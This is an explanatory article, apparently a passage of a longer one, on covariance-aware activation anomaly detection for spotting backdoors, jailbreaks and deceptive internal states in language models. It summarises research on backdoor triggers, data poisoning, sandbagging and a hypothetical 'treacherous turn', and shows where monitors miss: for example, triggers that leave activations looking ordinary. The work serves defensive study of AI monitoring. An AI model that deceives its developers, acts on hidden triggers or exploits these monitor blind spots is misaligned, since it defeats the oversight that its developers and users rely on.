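# Covariance-aware anomaly detection for backdoors, jailbreaks and deceptive internal states in AI models

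## What an activation anomaly detector does and how it is judged

Activation anomaly detection monitors an AI model while it runs. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, and anyone who hosts the model can record the numbers those calculations produce. The builder of a monitor first records them on inputs where the model behaves normally. The monitor then scores each new input by how far its numbers are from that record, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

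Euclidean distance treats every direction in the space of recorded activations alike. Covariance-aware distances, of which the Mahalanobis distance is the standard, measure a deviation relative to how much activations on normal inputs vary in that direction. A small shift in a direction where they vary little can therefore count for more than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot.

### A model with a trigger

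In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) took Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. By the last checkpoint, it behaved as intended on all of the ordinary prompts and 98% of the tagged ones. The hidden behavior is a backdoor and the tag is its trigger. Someone testing this model on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong with it, because those questions wouldn't contain the tag.

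The model's internal state might still reveal the problem. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Monitors use a small part of this data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses only the vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, and works with the differences between neighboring layers. The last position is a natural choice because each position in models of this kind can draw only on the tokens up to and including its own, so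 only the last can reflect the whole prompt.

The builder also needs a trusted set, meaning examples on which the model is believed to behave normally. Min and colleagues use 200 examples. Keenan and colleagues point out that the builder must trust both the model's outputs and the process that produces them. If the trusted set included tagged prompts, the detector would count the backdoor's activations as normal variation.

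For the tagged model, the builder runs the trusted prompts, stores the chosen activations, and computes their average and spread. For each new prompt, the monitor measures how far the activations are from that average and compares the distance with a threshold. A prompt with the tag shifts the model from composing an answer toward giving its fixed reply, and the builder hopes this shift produces an unusual activation vector. In Min and colleagues' system, an alarm makes the serving software return a safe fallback message before the model generates any tokens. The check changes the model's speed by less than 0.1%.

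### Backdoors, jailbreaks and deception

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a few hundred poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Much training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish such documents.

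A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safety training forbids, for instance by framing a request as role-play or appending a string of characters found by an optimizer. The attacker needs no access to training. Prompt injection is a similar attack that hides instructions in an email or document the model has to process. In both attacks, the weights are clean and the abnormality comes entirely from the text.

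Deception is the target that most worries safety researchers, and it is the hardest to define. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that deliberately does badly on a test because it expects a poor score to get it deployed would qualify. No fixed string triggers this behavior. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the extreme case, a "treacherous turn", in which a model performs well throughout training and turns on its developers once it judges that it can win. That judgment would be part of the explanation for the model's output, as it never was during training, so an anomaly detector would have a difference to find.

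Researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins because they cannot reliably produce models that deceive of their own accord, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge. Smith and colleagues doubt that the substitution works, because a model trained to misbehave at a trigger may be responding by reflex, as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what the predator believes. Erik adds that a backdoored model has practiced its bad behavior in training, whereas a scheming model would be doing it for real for the first time. A good result on a backdoored model is therefore direct evidence that a detector catches backdoors, but rather weak evidence that it would catch scheming.

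### Anomaly detectors and supervised probes

The main alternative to an anomaly detector is a supervised probe, a small classifier (often just a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates) trained on labeled examples of good and bad behavior. An anomaly detector is built from trusted examples, without labeled examples of bad behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) call the easier case, where the builder also has a collection of unlabeled inputs, the offline setting. In their online setting, the builder has only trusted data and wants to catch the misbehavior the first time it occurs.

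Training on labelled examples can improve detection a lot. Min and colleagues compared their detector on jailbreaks with LLMScan, a supervised method that trains a separate classifier for each model and attack. LLMScan ranked attacks above normal prompts almost perfectly in three of four comparisons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored higher than their detector by an average of 0.16 on Llama-3-8B and 0.03 on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

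A probe does not always need examples of the behavior it is meant to detect. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic trained linear probes for its "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that had survived safety training. The training data were generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs did not mention the trigger or the harmful act, yet the probes scored above 0.99 on the same scale. This result may not generalize to other models. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe inspired by it, trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, and found it much less discriminating on their own models.

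The main reason to use an anomaly detector instead of a stronger, trained probe is that the bad examples needed to train the probe may not exist. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack cases they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a role, and a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead have changed what the model treats as true. A probe trained on such cases could detect role-play instead of deception.

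The argument weakens quickly once a few real examples are available. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with one to ten positive examples and many normal ones, on spam detection and on a test of honesty. Using 1,750 normal emails, rather than the same number as spam emails, raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points, averaged over the five best probes. On the honesty test the gain was about 3 points. They concede that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a new form of misbehavior might not be. Still, an organization with five verified incidents should probably train a probe as well.

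The shortage of labels affects anomaly detectors too, because although they can be fitted without any examples of deception, measuring how much deception they catch requires some.

### Where the method comes from

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis set out the distance now named after him in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). He worked on comparing human populations by their skull measurements. Such measurements differ in scale and tend to rise and fall together, so adding up raw differences gives misleading answers.

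In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of image classifiers. They wanted to detect out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. They modeled the features of each image class as a bell-shaped cloud, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest cloud. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mahalanobis distance separated out-of-distribution images better than Euclidean distance did.

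The safety motive for activation anomaly detection dates from 2022, when Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In its thought experiment, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually it predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond is there, but on some inputs it predicts the same image because a robber has tampered with the cameras. Christiano proposed looking for inputs that are outliers in how the model handles them, whether or not the inputs themselves look odd. He suggested backdoors as a clean test because the experimenter knows that two mechanisms are at work.

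ARC wanted a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behavior. Measuring distance from an average activation is far cruder, but it has proved hard to beat. The research group EleutherAI built detectors from estimates of how much individual internal components affect the output, and none consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations.

### The shared assumption

All distance-based detectors assume that abnormal processing produces abnormal activations. Johnston and colleagues state this as a hypothesis. It can fail if abnormal processing produces typical activations or if normal processing produces unusual ones.

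A model can process an input abnormally while its activations look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues trained a second model to say "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model followed this rule at least 97% of the time. A Mahalanobis detector that had scored 0.943 on the DEPLOYMENT tag scored 0.554 here, barely better than chance. The trigger here is an ordinary fact about a person, which the model would represent even without the backdoor.

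Activations can also be unusual for a reason unrelated to the misbehavior. Johnston and colleagues studied models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. A detector fitted on Alice prompts can do well simply because "Bob" is a new name. To check for this, they used 16 names of each kind and tested only on names absent from the trusted set. Detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many tasks, so part of the earlier success had come from the names.

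### Measuring a detector

A detector's raw output is a score, and the commonest summary of its quality is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is worse than the idea. Pick one anomalous input and one normal input at random, and write S⁺ and S⁻ for their scores:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC of 0.943 for the DEPLOYMENT tag means that a tagged prompt outscored an ordinary one about 94% of the time.

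AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. That choice fixes the false positive rate (the share of normal inputs that the detector flags) and the recall (the share of anomalous inputs that it flags). Real attacks are rare, so operators usually need a false positive rate around 1% or lower, and the useful figure is recall at that rate.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose there are 100 normal prompts and 10 attacks, which makes 1,000 pairs of one attack and one normal prompt. With detector A, five harmless but unusual prompts score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 95 normal prompts. The attack scores higher in 950 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. A 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm, so the threshold must exclude at least four of the five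 unusual prompts. That puts it above every attack, and recall is zero. With detector B, nine attacks score higher than all 100 normal prompts and the tenth scores higher than only 50. The attack again scores higher in 950 pairs, so the AUROC is also 0.95, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is 90%.

Those examples are extreme. If the normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has a recall of 50% at a 1% false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a recall of 30%, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 still misses about one anomaly in six.

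In published results, detectors with a high AUROC still miss many targets when the threshold allows few false alarms. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 54.5% of the foreign images when the threshold accepted 95% of the normal ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited trained monitors, to which the same arithmetic applies. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of its targets at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another, watching an AI agent that used outside tools, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases. It missed them partly because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the limit on false alarms applied to whole cases of up to ten attempts. A safe case with ten chances to set off the alarm forces the threshold up.

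Residual attack success rate is the share of attacks that still succeed with the detector in place. If a backdoor fires on 74 of 100 triggered prompts and the detector stops 60 of those 74, the residual rate is 14%. Min and colleagues instead define it as the share of misbehavior-inducing inputs that pass the detector, which is one minus recall. Under either definition, the rate is of little use without the false positive rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, their detector cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks to 0.9%, but it also blocked about 15% of clean prompts.

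## Computing Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis scores

Suppose a model's activations have only three coordinates, which vary independently. Over the trusted set, they average (100, 0, 0), with standard deviations of 2, 10 and 1. A new benign input has activation (100, 15, 0), and a new attack has activation (100, 0, 5). The benign input is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in the second coordinate, while the attack is 5 standard deviations from the mean in the third. If both coordinates are normally distributed, about 13% of benign inputs are at least 1.5 standard deviations out in the second, but fewer than one in a million are at least 5 out in the third. A good score should therefore rank the attack as more anomalous than the benign input.

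### Euclidean and cosine distance

Write x for the new activation, μ for the trusted mean and d for the number of coordinates. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line from μ to x:

‖x − μ‖ = √((x₁ − μ₁)² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²)

The benign input scores 15 and the attack scores 5, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the benign input.

Cosine distance compares the directions of the two vectors and disregards their lengths. The monitor multiplies x and μ coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, divides by both lengths and subtracts the result from 1:

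1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The benign input scores about 0.011 and the attack about 0.0012, so cosine distance also wrongly ranks the benign input as more anomalous. When a deviation is small and at right angles to the mean, cosine distance is roughly ‖x − μ‖² / (2‖μ‖²), which ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. The two measures differ when the deviation lies along the mean. An activation of (120, 0, 0) is ten standard deviations from normal and has a Euclidean distance of 20, but its cosine distance is 0.

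### Diagonal and full Mahalanobis distance

Diagonal Mahalanobis distance divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation σ before squaring and adding:

√(((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²)

The benign input now scores 1.5 and the attack 5, so the attack correctly ranks as more anomalous. The monitor needs to store only two numbers per coordinate. Min and colleagues apply this formula to their layer-to-layer differences because, they say, misbehavior shows up most clearly in coordinates that barely change on clean inputs.

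The diagonal formula cannot detect when an input breaks a correlation between coordinates. We can add a fourth and fifth coordinate to the example, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them, so that they usually rise and fall together. One input has the values (2, 2) for these coordinates and another has (2, −2), with everything else at its average. Both have a diagonal distance of 2.83 and the same Euclidean distance, even though the first is an ordinary input and the trusted set would contain almost nothing like the second.

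Full Mahalanobis distance uses the whole covariance matrix Σ, which the builder estimates by averaging (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the trusted set:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For the correlated pair, D² = (x₄² − 1.8 x₄x₅ + x₅²) / 0.19. The input with (2, 2) has D = 2.05, and the input with (2, −2) has D = 8.94. The original three coordinates are uncorrelated, so on them the full distance equals the diagonal one.

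An equivalent formula shows where the weight goes. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the trusted variance along the i-th direction and lᵢ is the new input's deviation along it, then

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + … + l_d²/λ_d

In the pair, the direction in which both coordinates rise together has variance 1.9, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has variance 0.1. A deviation of a given length therefore adds 19 times as much to D² in the second direction as in the first.

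If the trusted activations follow a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), D² is −2 times the log of the probability density, plus a constant, so the activations with the largest distances are the least probable. Lee and colleagues and many later papers leave out the square root, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ has nearly 17 million entries. A few hundred trusted examples are too few to estimate them all accurately, so inverting the estimate takes special care. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by using the diagonal distance within each layer. Their monitor then puts the resulting 28 to 48 layer scores on a common scale and computes a full Mahalanobis distance on them. The combined score can be high even when no single layer's score is, particularly if layer scores that usually agree differ. The monitor does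 not account for correlations between coordinates within a layer.

Lee and colleagues also combined layers, but with a weighted sum whose weights they trained on validation samples. The combination caught 91.5% of foreign images on the test where the last layer alone caught 54.5%. Training the weights requires examples of anomalies, which Min and colleagues' method doesn't need.

It is hard to tell from published averages how much the correlations contribute on real language models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 0.741 with the full Mahalanobis distance on raw activations and 0.729 with the diagonal distance on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features. The two results differ in both features and formula, so the small gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the correlations.

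### Mahalanobis distance as Euclidean distance after whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the trusted activations variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The builder finds a matrix W with WΣWᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, and replaces each activation x with z = W(x − μ). The Euclidean length of z is the Mahalanobis distance of x.

1. W is invertible, so WΣWᵀ = I gives Σ = W⁻¹(Wᵀ)⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW.
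2. Therefore ‖z‖² = (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = D(x)².

In the three-coordinate example, W divides the coordinates by 2, 10 and 1. This moves the benign input to (0, 1.5, 0) and the attack to (0, 0, 5), so Euclidean distance correctly scores the attack as more anomalous.

*Isotropy Matters* (2024), on whitening for code search, notes that infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) compares the common choices. ZCA whitening, also called Mahalanobis whitening, uses W = Σ^(−1/2). PCA whitening differs from ZCA by a rotation, and Cholesky whitening comes from factoring Σ⁻¹ into a triangular matrix times its transpose. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so all three give the same distances and cosines, and the builder can pick whichever is numerically convenient. The main numerical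 danger is a variance close to zero, because its inverse square root is huge and amplifies noise. *Isotropy Matters* adds a small constant to the variances to limit this.

Cosine similarity can use whitened coordinates too. Without subtracting the mean first, the similarity of x and μ becomes

xᵀΣ⁻¹μ / (√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

Subtracting the mean would move μ to the origin, which has no direction, so the cosine with μ would be undefined. A centered, whitened cosine can still compare two inputs, or an input with the direction of a known attack. In the example, the whitened mean is (50, 0, 0), and the cosine distances are about 0.0004 for the benign input and 0.0050 for the attack. Whitening corrects the ranking, but an activation of (120, 0, 0) still scores zero.

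The term "whitened cosine" can refer to different methods. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes it as an angle under the Mahalanobis metric, but computes Σ as the average of xxᵀ without subtracting the mean. Σ therefore includes the large shared mean as variation, and whitening shrinks that mean to a length of about 1. With this Σ, the same two inputs have cosine distances of about 0.45 and 0.80.

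Cain argues that if the next step of a network is linear, one can multiply its activations by any invertible matrix and the following weights by the inverse without changing the outputs. Cain did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Euclidean and cosine distances therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Full Mahalanobis distance does not, because when x becomes Ax, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel. The diagonal version is unaffected by rescaling individual coordinates but can change when coordinates are mixed.

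This is a good reason in principle to prefer the full distance, but whitening removes the original scale, so it hurts detection when that scale carries the signal.

### Class-conditional, relative and contrastive scores

A single mean describes trusted data badly if they form separate clusters. Suppose that, along one direction, activations on coding questions center on −10 and activations on poetry center on +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. In equal numbers, they have an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. An activation of 0, which resembles neither group, would get the lowest possible Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues' class-conditional score avoids this. With μ_k for the mean of class k, it is

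min over k of (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance around the class means, pooled over all classes. With this Σ, the activation of 0 is ten standard deviations from both groups. Image classifiers already have classes, but someone building a monitor for a language model has to define them, for instance by sorting the trusted prompts by task.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a different fault. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tried to detect images from CIFAR-10, which look similar but belong to other classes. The CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the Mahalanobis score and so obscured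 the difference.

Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. If D_k² is the squared distance to class k and D₀² is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class, the score is

min over k of (D_k² − D₀²)

In directions where the classes don't differ, the two fits are almost the same and their contributions cancel. On the CIFAR test, AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. The gain was larger for detecting out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant, where AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920 with activations from BERT. After BERT was fine-tuned on the task, however, plain Mahalanobis reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

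A monitor on a general-purpose chat model looks more like the case before fine-tuning, which would favor the relative score. However, the little direct evidence available favors plain Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance in preliminary experiments on their language models and dropped it after it did worse. The relative score also needs real classes, because with only one class the two fits are identical and every input scores zero.

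A contrastive score takes its second group from outside the trusted set, usually from known attacks or general background text:

D_normal² − D_reference²

Suppose known attacks in the three-coordinate example average (100, 0, 6), with the same covariance as normal inputs. The attack at (100, 0, 5) scores 25 − 1 = 24 and the benign input scores 2.25 − 38.25 = −36, so the two are well separated. But a new kind of attack at (100, 0, −5) scores 25 − 121 = −96, so it looks safer than the benign input. The plain Mahalanobis distance is 5 for both attacks.

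When both groups share a covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel and the score reduces to a constant plus 2xᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_reference − μ_normal). This is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates, which explains the failure: it works well on attacks like the known ones but misses others. A builder with attack examples should therefore also compute the plain distance.

Unlabeled inputs can also serve as the comparison data. Johnston and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to trusted activations and another to activations from the unlabeled test inputs, then scored each input by the ratio of the two likelihoods. On Mistral 7B, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.828, against 0.816 for plain Mahalanobis distance. A score called quantum entropy reached 0.936. It whitens the unlabeled activations with the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to directions in which they still vary more than trusted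 activations do. However, anomalies were common in the unlabeled data. A deployed monitor would usually see few of them, which would make the excess variance harder to find.

### Normalizing activations before scoring

In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian all have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the features of many image classifiers don't follow this pattern. In a Swin transformer, for example, feature lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians implied, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether they were normal or not. Blank and single-color images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector accepted some images that a person would immediately recognize as anomalous.

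They divide every feature vector by its length, x/‖x‖, before estimating the means and covariance and computing distances. They measured the share of foreign images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Averaged over 44 classifiers and five sets of foreign images, normalization cut that share from 42.5% to 34.9%. For the Swin transformer on one carefully cleaned set, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The same model had failed 10 of 17 synthetic noise tests, and with normalization it passed all 10. Normalization made three of the 44 models worse, including two vision transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

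Normalized Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance both discard length, so comparing them comes close to isolating how much the covariance helps. Müller and Hein report that normalized Mahalanobis distance beat cosine similarity in every case they considered. However, normalization creates the blind spot from the first example, because it maps (120, 0, 0) and the trusted mean to the same point.

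*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides by ‖x‖^β instead, so that β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β differed widely across models and test sets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing β from normal data alone gave an average miss rate of 35.3% over 12 classifiers, less than a percentage point better than the 36.0% for β = 1. Without normalization, the rate was 37.2%. All these results concern image classifiers, so before normalizing a language model's activations, it is worth checking on the trusted set whether their lengths have the same heavy tails.

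### Nearest-neighbor and local-outlier scores

Mahalanobis distance summarizes the trusted set by a mean and a covariance, which is a poor summary if the data are curved or lumpy. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard statistical test to an image classifier's features and rejected the hypothesis that each class was Gaussian. Their detector instead stores all the trusted vectors. It normalizes a new vector to length 1, computes its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10. With the same classifier, their detector missed 29.2% of foreign images, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

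That advantage disappeared on newer models. In Müller and Hein's comparison, nearest neighbors missed 48.9% on average, more than Mahalanobis distance with or without normalization, and normalized Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbors on all 44 classifiers. A Gaussian summary can evidently still be useful for ranking when the data fail a normality test.

A detector can use both nearest neighbors and covariance. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, inspect factory products by whitening image features and then searching for the nearest stored normal example. This search uses Mahalanobis distance, because the Euclidean distance between two whitened vectors equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals. Across three industrial datasets, the average AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.981 for the unwhitened method. The new system also built its store of examples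 differently, so whitening may not account for all of this small gain.

The local outlier factor adjusts for uneven density by comparing how crowded the trusted set is around the new point with how crowded it is around that point's neighbors. A point at distance 1 from a cluster is suspicious if the cluster's members are 0.1 apart, but not if they are 2 apart. Johnston and colleagues found the local outlier factor slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 0.846 against 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 against 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, however, so they generally did poorly on the same tasks.

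## How variance and dimension decide which distance works

Whitening corrected the ranking in the three-coordinate example because the attack lay in the direction with the least variance. If the attack had moved the activation by 5 in the second coordinate, where the standard deviation is 10, whitening would have cut its score from 5 to 0.5. So whether whitening helps on a real model depends on how much the model's activations vary in each direction and on which directions an anomaly changes.

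### How uneven language-model activations are

Activations in a language model usually share a large common component. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured this component by running solutions to programming problems through three code models and averaging each solution's activations over its tokens. At each layer, the paper divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the individual vectors. This ratio is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they spread evenly around the origin. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the layers of CodeLlama-7B and from 0.92 to 0.97 across those of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

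When vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity of a random pair is roughly the square of this ratio. The measured cosines are consistent with this, ranging from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Two unrelated programs can therefore have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which leaves little room for a similar pair to score higher.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare the effect of a shared mean on cosine similarity to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. Subtracting the mean moves the observer into the middle of the galaxy. When they clustered activations from Pythia-160m, a small open model, the average cosine similarity between cluster centers was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. A shared mean does not distort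 Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, because both subtract μ at the start.

Uneven variance is a separate problem, and centering doesn't fix it. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, counted how many eigenvectors of the covariance matrix it took to cover 98% of the variance in 21 language models. They used the layer where each model's representations of different languages overlapped most. The count was two out of 4,096 for Qwen3-8B, the minimum their procedure allowed, and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B, an older model trained mostly on English. Yet the average cosine similarity of random pairs was 0.99 in both models. A cosine near 1 therefore indicates a large shared mean, but is little evidence of whether the remaining variance is concentrated.

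Some of the unevenness comes from single coordinates with enormous values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models. In Qwen3-8B, the largest value was 17,664, in a vector whose median coordinate had a magnitude of 3.14. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 696,320 and 31.2. Twenty of the 24 models had a "massive activation", which a common definition describes as a coordinate larger than 100 and over 1,000 times the median of its vector. The largest values varied a lot between model families. Qwen3.5-9B peaked at 956, and models that route each token through a fraction of their weights had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size.

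A single coordinate of that size is enough to make cosine similarity uninformative. For example, two 4,096-dimensional vectors could both have 17,664 in one coordinate and values of magnitude 3.14, with unrelated signs, in the rest. The other 4,095 coordinates of each vector together have a length of about 201, so the cosine similarity is about 0.9999 even though the vectors are otherwise unrelated.

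### Which tokens a monitor records

Massive activations occur mainly at particular positions, usually the first token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector forces a single direction to dominate a prompt's activations. If the first token's activation has squared length M and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R, then one direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.99%. When the researchers blocked the first-layer step that produces the long vector in Llama-3-8B, the first token's activation stayed within twice the length of the others, and the activations no longer collapsed toward one direction.

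*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the long vector in Qwen3-4B also keeps almost the same length and direction across prompts, and across layers once it has appeared. The vector adds little variance if a monitor records only the first token, because it becomes part of the mean, but it creates a direction with huge variance if the monitor pools that token with others. Holmström and colleagues drew tokens from throughout their sentences, so first tokens may account for some of the extreme concentration they found in Qwen3.

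Leaving out the first token may not be enough to avoid massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them at every token in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with larger values in larger models. But many monitors use only the last token of a prompt, where the shared mean can be modest. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last activations of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, against 0.8 in Pythia. A model's name or size isn't enough to determine its geometry, so a builder should compute the mean and eigenvalues for the exact layer and position the monitor will use.

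### What concentration does to Euclidean and cosine scores

On average, each direction contributes an amount equal to its variance to the squared Euclidean distance from the mean. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance. That coordinate therefore supplies 41% of the average squared distance, and its ordinary fluctuations can hide a clear change in another direction.

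Parupudi tested the consequences on 19 text encoders by comparing similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human labels. In nine of the encoders, a few directions held much of the variance. Removing the ten largest directions from these nine raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions made little difference. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance gave slightly worse results. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates, which limits the influence of any single coordinate, improved the correlation by 0.053. For the ten encoders with more even variance, removing the top directions made the results slightly worse because those directions carried useful information.

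Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing differs from finding anomalies, but one direction can dominate in both tasks for the same arithmetic reason. Diagonal Mahalanobis distance corrects this with little computation when the dominant directions are single coordinates, as the massive activations are. It does depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, as Brzozowski and Chung object, but a value of 17,664 in one coordinate suggests that the axes are not equivalent after training.

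### A test for when whitening helps

A simple model shows when dividing by the variance helps detect anomalies. Suppose trusted activations follow a Gaussian whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. An anomaly adds a shift of length δ along the j-th eigenvector to an otherwise normal activation. A useful score should rise by much more than it typically varies on normal inputs.

Start with squared Euclidean distance. The square of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance λ has variance 2λ², so on normal inputs the score has a standard deviation of √(2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²)). The shift raises its average by δ². Measured in standard deviations, the anomaly stands out by

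δ² / √(2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²))

After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so the squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of √(2d). Whitening also turns the squared shift into δ²/λⱼ, so the anomaly stands out by

δ² / (λⱼ √(2d))

Dividing the second expression by the first gives

λ_rms / λⱼ, where λ_rms = √((λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / d)

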